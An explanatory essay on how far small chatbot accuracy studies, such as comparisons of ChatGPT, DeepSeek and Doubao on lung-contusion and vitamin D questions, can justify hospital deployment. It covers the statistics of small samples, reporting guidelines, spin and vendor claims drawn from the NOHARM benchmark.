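# From Chatbot Accuracy Studies to Clinical Deployment: What Evidence Should Hospitals Require?

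## What is a chatbot comparison, and what must be true for it to justify clinical use?

A chatbot comparison is a study in which researchers put the same set of medical questions to two or more chatbots and score the answers. Such studies became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) counted at least 137 studies of chatbots as health advisers from the first year, with very uneven reporting. A comparison needs no patients, and a small team can run one from a web browser. The resulting ranking seems useful to a doctor or hospital choosing between products, but several other things must be true before the best score shows that a chatbot is fit for use on a ward.

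### Twenty questions about a bruised lung

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, tested how well three chatbots popular in China explain pulmonary contusion, a bruise of the lung tissue typically caused by a road accident or a fall. The researchers, from two hospitals in Sichuan, drew candidate questions from Google search data, three Chinese health websites and two sets of trauma guidelines. They merged duplicates and dropped off-topic questions, then two emergency physicians and a thoracic surgeon reviewed the rest, leaving twenty. The researchers wrote the final versions themselves and tried to use plain patient language, but some of the wording is still technical. One question includes the phrase "routine prophylactic antibiotics", which few patients would type.

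On 18 August 2026, the team entered each question once, in a fresh window, on the public websites of ChatGPT (GPT-5.6), DeepSeek (V4-Pro) and ByteDance's Doubao (Doubao-Seed-2.1), collecting 60 answers in total. They switched off web search and the slower "reasoning" mode. No doctor answered the same questions for comparison.

Physicians then scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. One rater treated a 1-to-5 scale as yes or no, so the team discarded all of that rater's scores. A senior emergency physician repeated the assessment, and every published quality score comes from that one person. Agreement with another physician, whose ratings served as a check, ranged from moderate on overall quality (an intraclass correlation of 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement) to excellent (0.91) on a scale designed for medical AI. A website calculated the readability scores.

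| Measure (median, unless stated) | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Quality Score, overall usefulness (1–5) | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| mDISCERN, sources, balance and admitted uncertainty (5–25) | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| QAMAI, quality of medical AI answers (6–30) | 26 | 24 | 20 |
| EQIP, quality of written patient information (0–100%) | 75 | 70 | 61.25 |
| PEMAT, understandability (0–100%) | 83.5 | 79 | 73 |
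| PEMAT, whether the reader can act on it (0–100%) | 80 | 80 | 58.5 |
| Flesch–Kincaid, US school grade needed to read it | 16.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Answers with at least one content deficiency | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Doubao scored lowest on nearly every quality measure. ChatGPT and DeepSeek each led on some measures, but the difference between them was not statistically significant on any of the six quality scales. Even Doubao's gap looks smaller on EQIP, because all three medians fall in the band its designers defined as good quality with minor issues. ChatGPT's answers were also the hardest to read, at university level, while public health bodies usually recommend about a sixth-grade level.

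Of the 44 deficiencies the raters found, 23 were omissions, 11 were hallucinations (fabricated or unsupported content, such as an invented drug dose), six were outdated advice and four were plain errors.

Xu and colleagues rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek above Doubao, but advised patients to use all three only as a supplement to professional advice, and said their results assessed the answers, not clinical effectiveness. Such caution is common in these studies. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tests five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, says its results do not establish stable rankings, user comprehension or real-world safety, among other things. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a larger test for health chatbots that can also carry out tasks, explicitly tells readers not to treat its scores as "procurement signals". So readers who take a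 ranking as support for clinical use are often drawing a conclusion that the paper itself does not.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the degree to which answers agree with a reference standard, which is whatever the researchers count as the right answer, such as a guideline, a laboratory result or an expert panel's judgement. Multiple-choice answers can be scored by counting, but someone has to judge free text, and the standard they judge it against matters a good deal. In their methods, Xu and colleagues name a reference standard for spotting deficiencies, made up of two guidelines plus "current practice" in several areas. In their introduction and limitations, however, they write that they did not assess accuracy against any external reference standard. The two statements are just about compatible, since the guidelines governed the list of deficiencies and not the quality scores.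 But the paper does not report what share of ChatGPT's answers was correct.

Many comparisons use vignettes instead of standalone questions. A vignette is a written description of an invented or simplified patient case, including age, symptoms and test results. The chatbot has to use it to produce a diagnosis or a plan. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, treat vignettes, scenarios and question lists all as tools for an initial assessment of a chatbot's performance.

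External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other patients, users, places and times. The neurologist Peter Rothwell put it as a question in the title of a 2005 article cited in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026): "to whom do the results of this trial apply?"

The last distinction is between a patient outcome and a proxy outcome. A patient outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, treatment failure, admission to hospital or death. A proxy outcome is a substitute measure that is quicker or cheaper to collect. Every measure in the table above is a proxy. The understandability score, for instance, is a physician's opinion of a text, and no patient with a bruised lung was tested on whether they understood it. A proxy is acceptable evidence when earlier research has linked it to patient outcomes, as it has linked blood pressure to stroke. Researchers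 would still have to show such a link for ratings of chatbot answers.

### The model and the product

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers a written prompt piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. A chatbot is the program through which a person talks to the model. On its own, the model has no information about a particular patient, the hospital's antibiotic policy or today's date. A person or software has to add this information to the prompt, and most of what distinguishes a hospital product from the model alone is software that does this.

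*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that staff at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built around Qwen3-235B, a freely available Chinese model. When a doctor types a question, the software adds the date, the hospital's location and the doctor's name and role. It then adds the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and vaccinations from the hospital's record system, which the American company Epic supplies. Next come up to 20 clinical documents, limited to 50,000 characters in total. The software can also include the ten most recent letters and reports from other Brussels providers. If the question calls for literature, the model searches a selection of published papers and receives the three that look most relevant. Engineers call this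 retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches text from a trusted source and gives it to the model to use in its answer.

Each of these steps can fail even when the model works well. During the Brussels pilot, one doctor complained that the assistant could apparently access imaging reports but not pathology. The cause was an indexing fault in the hospital's data connection, which no exam score for Qwen3 could have predicted.

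The same model can score very differently from one product to another, depending on how the software selects the notes it reads. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models at Stanford on 508 questions about real patients' records, varying how the software selected notes for each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a low-cost Google model, recovered 43% of the facts in clinician-validated answers when given the most recent notes, and about 61% when a search step picked out passages by meaning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 78% with the most recent notes, but scored 8 points lower when it directed its own searches.

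Chatbot comparisons differ in whether they test consumer products or the underlying models. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of questions on vegetarian and vegan diets, compares products as the public uses them, with their settings recorded. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, on vision loss from brain disease, the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps. Either choice is defensible, but a buyer has to know which one the researchers made.

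### Five premises between a ranking and a purchase

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the general form of the problem. The measured scores M(F) of a set of models F rarely support a conclusion I on their own, but they can support it together with further assumptions A, written M(F) ∧ A → I. Going from "chatbot X scored best" to "use chatbot X" requires five assumptions, any one of which can be false while the other four are true.

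1. The score is reliable. If the researchers ran the test again, with fresh answers and other competent raters, they would get roughly the same scores in the same order. This premise fails by itself when the ranking is luck: one chatbot really is better, and would be better on the wards too, but the study happened to put its rival on top.

2. The score holds for real questions and real records. The chatbot does about as well on what users actually type, and on the records that hospitals actually keep, as it did on the test items. Here the failure is a sound, repeatable test that is easier than life. A patient writes that it hurts to breathe since the crash and forgets to mention the blood thinner.

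3. Users decide better with the tool than without it. The user may be a patient wondering whether to go back to the emergency department or a doctor choosing a scan. A chatbot can give the right answer to a real question and change nothing, because the reader skims it, distrusts it or knew it already. The comparison that counts is with current practice. Beating Doubao leaves it open whether ChatGPT beats a leaflet or a phone call to the ward.

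4. Patients do better as a result. The improved decisions have to lead to better health, after subtracting any harm the tool does. Suppose that doctors with the tool send the right patients for CT more often and find more small contusions. If the treatment is still pain relief, oxygen and observation, those patients may recover no faster.

5. The product bought is the one tested. It has to match in everything that affects the answers: model version, built-in instructions, document search, connection to records, settings. A careful trial might establish all of the above for one product, and the hospital might then sign a contract for another one with the same brand name.

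Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such steps to the spans of a bridge, an image they take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail, and strengthening another step does not help. For example, using two thousand questions instead of twenty would greatly improve reliability but would not support the premise about users' decisions.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, define the evaluation–deployment gap as the difference between a model's performance in use and its performance in testing, R_D(f) − R_B(f), and treat it as roughly a sum of contributions, one for each assumption that fails. They divide the assumptions into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions concern the conversations, for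 example whether patients or doctors wrote the questions, and researchers can check them by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do after reading the answer and what happens to the patient. The premises about decisions and about patients' health are both outcome assumptions, so a test that ends with the chatbot's answer cannot check them, however good its questions are.

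The same difficulty arose earlier with medical scanners. In 1991, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury proposed six levels for judging diagnostic imaging: technical performance, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's thinking, effect on treatment, effect on the patient, and costs and benefits to society. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* later adapted these levels to AI software. A chatbot comparison reaches at most the second level, diagnostic accuracy.

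A hospital must also weigh things that the five premises don't cover, including price and privacy. The premises cover fairness only in part. For any decision based on scores, Freiesleben and Zezulka set a separate condition that the resulting rule be fair across subgroups. A tool could improve average outcomes but still work badly for patients with a poor command of the language.

### Who draws the inference

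Four kinds of decision-maker may go from a chatbot ranking to clinical use, and they rely on different premises. The first is the individual clinician, who can open a public chatbot on a phone without asking anyone. According to an American Medical Association survey reported by HealthLeaders, 81% of physicians now use AI of some kind in their practice. Such a clinician may well be using something close to the product in a published comparison, but no institution checks the other four premises.

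A hospital's AI or purchasing committee decides for all staff, and the product it considers usually includes other components besides the model. At a hospital in Brussels, the medical directors authorised the assistant collectively, after consulting the data protection officer and a network of physicians from several specialties. Griot and colleagues explain that the hospital tests each new model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on tasks of its own. It releases or rejects the model only after the physicians in the network have then tried it in real work for a fixed period.

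*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 American hospitals for 2025. Among hospitals that used AI to write portal messages to patients, 77% relied solely on tools from the vendor of their record system. For discharge summaries, the share was 67%. In those hospitals, the vendor probably has most of the say over which model is used, and much of the control over whether the product in use still matches anything that researchers have tested.

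Finally, national and regional purchasers, which buy or reimburse for many hospitals at once, have the most reason to ask for evidence about patients' health, and some already do for other technologies. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, reports that the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the country's largest public insurance programmes, use Fryback and Thornbury's levels among other frameworks when they decide what to reimburse. Manufacturers of such tests typically bring the data on technical performance and accuracy that the regulator wanted, but those data may not be enough for the payer.

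## How much can a small accuracy study show?

A hospital that buys a chatbot because of its ranking is assuming, first, that the score is reliable. Most published comparisons leave out the information readers would need to check this.

### What the studies leave out

The systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) screened 7,752 articles, found 137 eligible early studies, and recorded what each had reported. Nearly all of them tested ChatGPT.

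| What the researchers did or reported | Studies, out of 137 |
|---|---|
| Fully described the model version | 1 (0.7%) |
| Gave the date on which they asked the questions | 54 (39%) |
| Judged answers by their own opinion, citing no source | 89 (65%) |
| Discussed patient safety | 44 (32%) |
| Printed the chatbots' answers in full | 65 (47%) |
| Kept raters from knowing which chatbot they were scoring | 16 (12%) |
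| Repeated questions to check that the answers were consistent | 3 (2%) |

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. For example, researchers in 59 studies at least reported whether they had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4. But almost none calculated in advance how many questions their study needed. The search ended on 27 October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so these figures describe early studies, for which there was no specific reporting guideline.

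Later studies have many of the same weaknesses. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty-one used vignettes or other constructed cases, 24 did not blind their raters, and 11 had fewer than 50 cases. Most asked each question only once. Twelve had no expert comparison and scored the models against each other or against the text of a guideline. The share of studies with blinded raters is higher than in the earlier review (7 of 31, against 16 of 137), but the two reviews had different topics and inclusion criteria, so this is weak evidence of progress. In eye care, *Accuracy and Effectiveness of AI-Powered Systems in Patient Counseling, Education, and Management* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) found 39 studies up to the end of May 2026, many of which still relied on simulated questions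 and ratings of the output.

A more careful example is Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, from a children's hospital in Suzhou. The team narrowed 92 candidate questions about vitamin D deficiency in children to 44 and prepared reference answers from clinical guidelines before asking any chatbot. Between 10 and 15 May 2026, they put each question once to ChatGPT, Gemini, Qianwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. Five health professionals then scored the 220 answers, with the chatbots' names removed and the order shuffled. They judged 20 answers (9.1%) unsafe. ChatGPT had the highest share of safe answers (95.5%) and Doubao the lowest (86.4%).

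This is clearly better work than most of what came before it. It still has only 44 questions.

### Eighteen out of twenty against fifteen out of twenty

Suppose chatbot A answers 18 of 20 questions correctly (90%) and chatbot B answers 15 (75%). A buyer wants to know how the two would do on all questions of this kind, and these 20 are only a sample, so the gap is less decisive than it looks in a results table.

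A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. The simplest textbook formula works badly for small samples with high scores: for chatbot A it gives 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values. With p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96, it is

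(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 70% to 97% for A and about 53% to 89% for B. So A might really be right seven times in ten and B almost nine times in ten.

Overlapping intervals do not settle the matter, however, because both chatbots answered the same questions. A paired test makes better use of the data. Suppose the answers fall out like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
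|---|---|---|
| A right | 14 | 4 |
| A wrong | 1 | 1 |

The fifteen questions that both chatbots got right or both got wrong do not show which chatbot is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other five. A alone was right on four of these and B alone on one. If the chatbots were equally good, each of the five would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one, in either direction, would be (1 + 5 + 5 + 1)/32, so p = 0.375. Five disagreements can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since even a split of five to nil gives p = 0.0625. With 60 questions and the same proportions, the split would be twelve to three, and p would fall to 0.035.

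A study this small can also rank the less accurate product first. Suppose chatbot A's true accuracy is 85% and chatbot B's is 80%, and their errors are independent. On 20 questions, B will outscore A about 26% of the time and tie with it another 15%. Testing more chatbots also inflates the winner's score. If five chatbots each have a true accuracy of 80%, the chance that at least one scores 90% or more on a 20-question test is about two in three, and the researchers would then report a leader among five equally good products.

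The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that the products are equal. Shi and colleagues compared safety with Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two products, and got p = 0.448. They warn against reading this as equal safety, and the confidence intervals support the warning. ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers out of 44, which is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 15%. Doubao gave six, which is consistent with a rate from about 6% to 27%. Doubao could therefore give unsafe answers many times as often as ChatGPT, or slightly less often.

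A sample of 44 questions can be far too small for some outcomes, but it was enough to detect differences that recurred from one question to the next. Doubao's answers were significantly harder to read than the other four chatbots' answers on four of the six readability formulas. ChatGPT also scored significantly higher than Gemini and DeepSeek on accuracy, although the team described the overall difference in accuracy among the five as small to moderate.

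What researchers count as one observation also matters. Shi and colleagues treat their study as 44 paired questions, although they collected 220 answers. By contrast, *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* puts 20 questions to five models and names the 100 responses as its unit of analysis. Five answers to one hard question tend to be wrong together, so treating them as independent in a statistical test would overstate the strength of the evidence.

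None of these calculations shows how the results might change with a different choice of topic. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which Google's Bard answered all 120 multiple-choice questions correctly and beat ChatGPT-4 (p < 0.001), and another in which ChatGPT-4 beat Bard by 83% to 76%. The low p-value in the first study makes it unlikely that the result was due to chance in which 120 questions were drawn. The two studies probably asked different kinds of questions, and each ranking may have been right for the kind it tested. Across the 168 studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, the leading model still varied by specialty, with Bard first in orthopaedics, Bing Chat in urology and ChatGPT-4 in dentistry.

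### No harmful answers in sixty

Accuracy is usually high enough for a small sample to give at least a rough estimate of it. Dangerous answers are rarer, so a small sample gives a much less reliable estimate of how often they occur.

If a team collects 60 answers from one chatbot and finds none harmful, the chatbot could still be giving harmful answers to about one question in twenty. When the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, that rate is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 60 answers, it is 3/60, or 5%.

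The same rule also gives the number of answers needed to support a safety claim. To rule out a rate of harmful answers above 1 in 1,000, a research team or a hospital running its own test needs about 3,000 answers, none of them harmful. At three minutes an answer, that is 150 hours of work for one rater. The answers also have to come from different questions. Asking twenty questions 150 times each would produce 3,000 answers but leave every other question untested.

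The rule also assumes that the questions resemble the ones people will ask. The vitamin D set contained one question explicitly about emergency care, which each chatbot answered once, and one on overdose, interactions and other safety matters. Recurring faults in the 20 unsafe answers included blaming vague symptoms on vitamin D deficiency, recommending tests too broadly and encouraging parents to diagnose bone problems themselves. Faults like these probably cause more needless tests and worry than deaths, so the 9.1% rate of unsafe answers is little help in estimating how often a chatbot would mishandle a seizure.

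Average scores make this worse, because many good answers can outweigh a terrible one. Suppose chatbot C scores 5 out of 5 on nineteen questions and 1 on the twentieth, where it tells the parents of a baby having a seizure to wait until Monday. Its mean is 4.8 and its median is 5. Chatbot D scores 4 on every question and tells the parents to take the baby to hospital, but it ranks below C on both averages.

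The Suzhou study showed a similar but milder pattern. Doubao had the highest median score for overall quality, 5 out of 5, and tied for the top score for the quality of written patient information. It also gave the most unsafe answers, which a reader would have had no reason to suspect from the quality scores alone.

### Asking again, and asking another rater

*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that identical input to a chatbot can lead to different output. This can happen even if nobody has changed the chatbot, because the software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. Among the infectious disease studies, Gorenshtein and colleagues found four that reported inconsistent answers to repeated questions or contradictions within a single conversation.

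A study that asks each question once cannot detect whether a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. If a chatbot gives the right dose of a drug 90% of the time and a dangerous dose the other 10%, a single run has a 90% chance of marking it correct. To have a 95% chance of catching the wrong dose at least once, the researchers would have to ask the question 29 times. Few teams would do that for every question, but they could do it for the handful where a mistake would be most harmful. The study would still need enough different questions, because repeated runs only measure how consistent the answers are.

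Raters also vary, and simple percentage agreement can look impressive when most answers are fine. If two raters each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, the usual statistic, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. If these two actually agree on 91% of answers, their kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is only moderate. In the vitamin D study, the five raters reached a kappa of 0.84 for safety, which is very good. In the bruised-lung comparison, one physician gave every published quality score, so readers have to rely much more on that physician's judgement.

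Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example when they use the same scoring sheet and share a mistaken belief about a dose. A written reference standard therefore matters, but 89 of the 137 early studies had nothing firmer than the researchers' own opinion.

Blinding addresses a different risk, that a rater who expects ChatGPT to be good will mark it generously. Removing the chatbots' names may not be enough, because their answers differ in length, layout and tone, and someone who uses them every day may recognise the style. Shi and colleagues kept the original formatting because parents would see it, and did not test whether the raters could guess which chatbot wrote each answer. They accurately describe their procedure as "de-identified and randomized rather than fully blinded". Removing the formatting would have improved the blinding, but the raters would then have scored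 the answers in a form that parents never see.

### CHART and TRIPOD-LLM

Two guidelines now set out what such studies should report. Huo and colleagues, several of whom also carried out the review of 137 studies, developed CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. They took 120 candidate items from that review, surveyed 531 people about them in two rounds, and settled the final list in three meetings of a 48-member panel. According to the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of reporting guidelines, six journals published CHART simultaneously.

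The checklist has 12 items with 39 subitems. Researchers should report the name, version and release date of each model, when and where they asked the questions, and the full answers. They should also say whether they asked each question in a separate chat session, what reference standard they used, whether the raters were blinded, and how they determined the sample size. A separate subitem covers potentially harmful answers.

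*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is broader. It adapts an older guideline for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis, and covers medical research on language models in general, from building a new one to evaluating one in a hospital. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. For a chatbot comparison, the most useful ones concern the consistency of the output, the qualifications and instructions of the people judging it, and how far those people agreed. A panel is due to meet every three months to discuss updates.

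Uptake of reporting guidelines is uneven. Two recent comparisons, one on lung cancer prognosis and one on vegetarian and vegan diets, follow CHART, and *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* comes with a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist. But of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, only one cited a reporting guideline for language models and none printed its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to research on kidney disease and found that details of the models and prompts were often missing.

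Full compliance with the guidelines would not solve the main problem. Neither is meant for judging the quality of a study, according to its developers. A team meets CHART's subitem on sample size by explaining how it chose the number, even if the only reason is that a sample of 20 seemed manageable. CHART also has researchers describe "any evaluation of reproducibility", so a team that did no such evaluation can still comply.

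The vitamin D study shows the difference. Shi and colleagues state that they chose the sample size for practical reasons, ran each question once, and did not involve any parents in checking the questions. They report that they could not confirm which variant of DeepSeek they had tested, and that Doubao's latest update fell on the last day of data collection. They also print the instruction they put before every question, which told the chatbot to "clearly state when medical evaluation or urgent care is needed". Few worried parents would type that, and it may well have made the answers safer. Good reporting lets a reader see all of these limits, but a reader who wants to know how the chatbots behave without the instruction, or on a second attempt, still needs another study.

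### What small studies are good for

The strongest argument for small accuracy studies is that they can expose failures. They also cost little, and a few clinicians can finish one in weeks, while the product they tested is still on sale. Larger studies take longer, and the model may have changed by the time they appear.

One bad answer is sometimes enough to reveal a serious problem, even without a confidence interval. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-3.5 drew up a plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. It recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had shown that starting so early increases deaths. That error shows a serious problem with GPT-3.5 at least, though the model is now long out of date.

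The same review also includes two studies of real patients. In one, GPT-4 produced a potentially harmful management plan for seven of 44 people with bloodstream infections (16%). The Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 29%, and even the low end would be unacceptable for a tool working unsupervised. In the other, which had only seven patients, GPT-4o matched the specialists on every choice of antibiotic but got the isolation precautions wrong for five. A test of antibiotic choice alone, however large, would have missed those errors. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* used only ten questions about common emergency complaints and found that none of four chatbots consistently told people when to seek further care.

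A handful of cases can show that a product fails often, but it takes thousands to show that it rarely does. A poor result in a small study can therefore be a reasonable basis for a hospital to reject a product, while a good result would justify only a more demanding test.

Small studies can also help explain a failure. In one study, a model looked for bloodstream infections caused by central lines (tubes placed in a large vein). It correctly ruled out such an infection in only 35% of the patients who did not have one. Eleven of 17 errors occurred because information was missing from the part of the record the model received. When the researchers supplied that information, the figure rose to 75%. A hospital could act on that result by changing what the software retrieves, without waiting for a better model.

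Many small studies can together serve as a large one, but only if their questions and scoring methods are comparable. Gorenshtein and colleagues planned to pool 31 studies but could not, because the tasks and outcome measures varied too much. Alharbi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about 39 studies in eye care. Wang and colleagues did pool their studies, but their search ended in October 2024 and the models they ranked are now obsolete.

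A small team would probably learn more by asking different questions. A good chatbot will answer most of 44 general questions about vitamin D correctly. If the team instead wrote 44 questions about seizures, breathing trouble, overdoses and babies with chronic illness, and asked each several times, it would be much more likely to find answers that could kill a child, although the error rate would not describe ordinary use.

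## How do such results become endorsements and purchases?

Research teams seldom tell hospitals to buy the chatbot that scored highest, and they often include cautions like those in the bruised-lung study. Stronger claims tend to appear later, in headlines, press releases and sales pages about the result. Yet adopters mostly give reasons other than such results for taking up a product, such as time saved, a link to the record system, or staff and patients already using something similar.

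### Conclusions that outrun the results

Medical researchers call this problem spin. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) defines it as biased reporting that makes results look better than an objective assessment would. Perlis notes that many clinicians may read little beyond the abstract, and that people who read a spun abstract are more likely to believe the study had a favourable result.

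Spin is common in research on treatments. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (2015) found at least one example in 107 of 128 abstracts (84%). The most common kind was causal language that the study design could not support. For example, researchers who studied seven patients before and after a drug wrote that it "increases" oxygen in the brain. In 34 abstracts the researchers left out harms or played them down, and in 13 they claimed that two treatments were equivalent because the difference was not statistically significant. A team comparing chatbots could easily make either of the last two mistakes, since a good average can hide a dangerous answer and 44 questions are too few to show that two products are equally safe.

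Nobody seems to have counted how many chatbot comparisons contain spin, and the 84% figure can't be assumed to apply to them. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (2017) also found, across 35 reports, that definitions of spin vary a good deal between reviews. The nearest work concerns older kinds of medical AI. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (2023) borrowed its criteria from research on clinical trials and prognosis because none existed for prediction models. Such criteria now exist, and the planned *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction* will use them, counting as spin any reporting that leads readers to overestimate how well a result would transfer to other settings.

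Even a fair paper can be summarized unfairly. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, using 60 written vignettes, of an American service that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature it retrieves. The title states the conclusion and appropriately qualifies it with "in a structured test", but people repeating the finding are likely to drop those words first.

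Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that the service gave in reply to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they state in the paper's abstract that they did not check whether the references support the answers. OpenEvidence advertises its answers as "sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". The study supports "sourced" and "cited" but did not test "grounded". This matters because the reviewers in *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found that the service sometimes misinterpreted papers it had cited correctly.

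### One benchmark and three winners

A clear recent example of a test result becoming marketing is NOHARM, a safety test from ARISE, a research network led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent electronically to specialists at an academic medical centre, plus 1,000 versions of those cases with details changed. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the researchers counted how often each AI system's advice could lead to severe harm. The rate ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across individual models, compared with 37% for doing nothing for any patient.

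Four products built for clinicians, all of which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest error rates. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four.

The team released a revised version of the study in July 2026. Within the month, three vendors announced good news: Doximity (2026), which runs a professional network for American doctors; OpenEvidence (2026); and the medical education company AMBOSS, in *Independent benchmark* (2026).

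| Vendor | Date | Announcement | Basis in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doximity | 15 July | Its assistant "outranks" OpenEvidence and the leading general models | The four clinical products did not differ significantly in severe errors |
| OpenEvidence | 20 July | Physicians chose it over all other outside chatbots combined | 22.3% of responses against 19.8%, in one arm of a trial with 101 physicians |
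| AMBOSS | 28 July | Its assistant "ranks #1 again", ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health | As for Doximity |

These claims could all be true. Even among four equally good products, one will have the highest score. The study also uses several measures, including the rate of severe errors, the share of recommended actions that were right and the share of necessary actions that the system recommended, so different products can come first on different measures. In its quarterly results, Doximity called its assistant the "top-performing U.S.-based model" in NOHARM, which could be true even if AMBOSS, which is German, scored higher. But the vendors lack evidence that a hospital switching from one of these products to another would see fewer dangerous answers.

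OpenEvidence took what it called a "central finding" from the trial that Wu and colleagues ran alongside the benchmark, and did not claim the top score. Each of the 101 physicians wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The free-choice arm therefore had 202 plans, and the announced percentages correspond to 45 made with OpenEvidence and 40 with the other outside chatbots. If each of those 85 plans had been equally likely to fall in either group, a gap of five or more would occur about two times in three. Physicians wrote more than three-quarters of the free-choice plans without OpenEvidence.

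In the same release, OpenEvidence told readers to take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" and argued that doctors' choices are the more demanding test, since doctors stop using tools that fail them. A busy physician does soon drop a tool that is slow or obviously wrong. But the errors in NOHARM were mostly omissions, and a doctor who needed advice may not notice that the answer left out a necessary test. Wu and colleagues also found that only some of the tools physicians picked themselves were associated with better plans.

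Fortune (2026) simplified matters further, reporting that the team ran 1,100 real clinical cases through each model, when there were 100 real cases and 1,000 variations on them. The variations are useful for testing whether irrelevant details throw a model off, and they lowered every model's performance, but they are not new clinical problems.

Fortune also reported that OpenEvidence disputed Doximity's score. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, objected to letting "AIs with perfect memories" ask for a second test. Wu and colleagues had kept some cases private to guard against memorisation. Two models they trained on the published cases scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. No product they tested showed this pattern, which is good evidence that the products had not memorised the published cases. The comparison would not detect a system that had kept the private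 questions from an earlier run.

The rankings come from automated tests, but clinicians use the products by hand, so a buyer might care more about another result. When Wu and colleagues tried a range of clinical AI products by hand, as a doctor would, every product tested both ways did worse than it had through its programming interface. They caution that the two rounds of testing happened at different times, which may explain part of the gap.

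Vendors can identify the weaknesses of small studies very well when their own products do badly in them. Spichak (2026) describes an unfavourable comparison that Nadler objected to, citing "data contamination". UpToDate, an established reference service, complained of a "limited, non-reproducible sample" and the lack of a rigorous reference standard. These objections may well be right, but they would apply equally to many of the comparisons in which a vendor's product wins.

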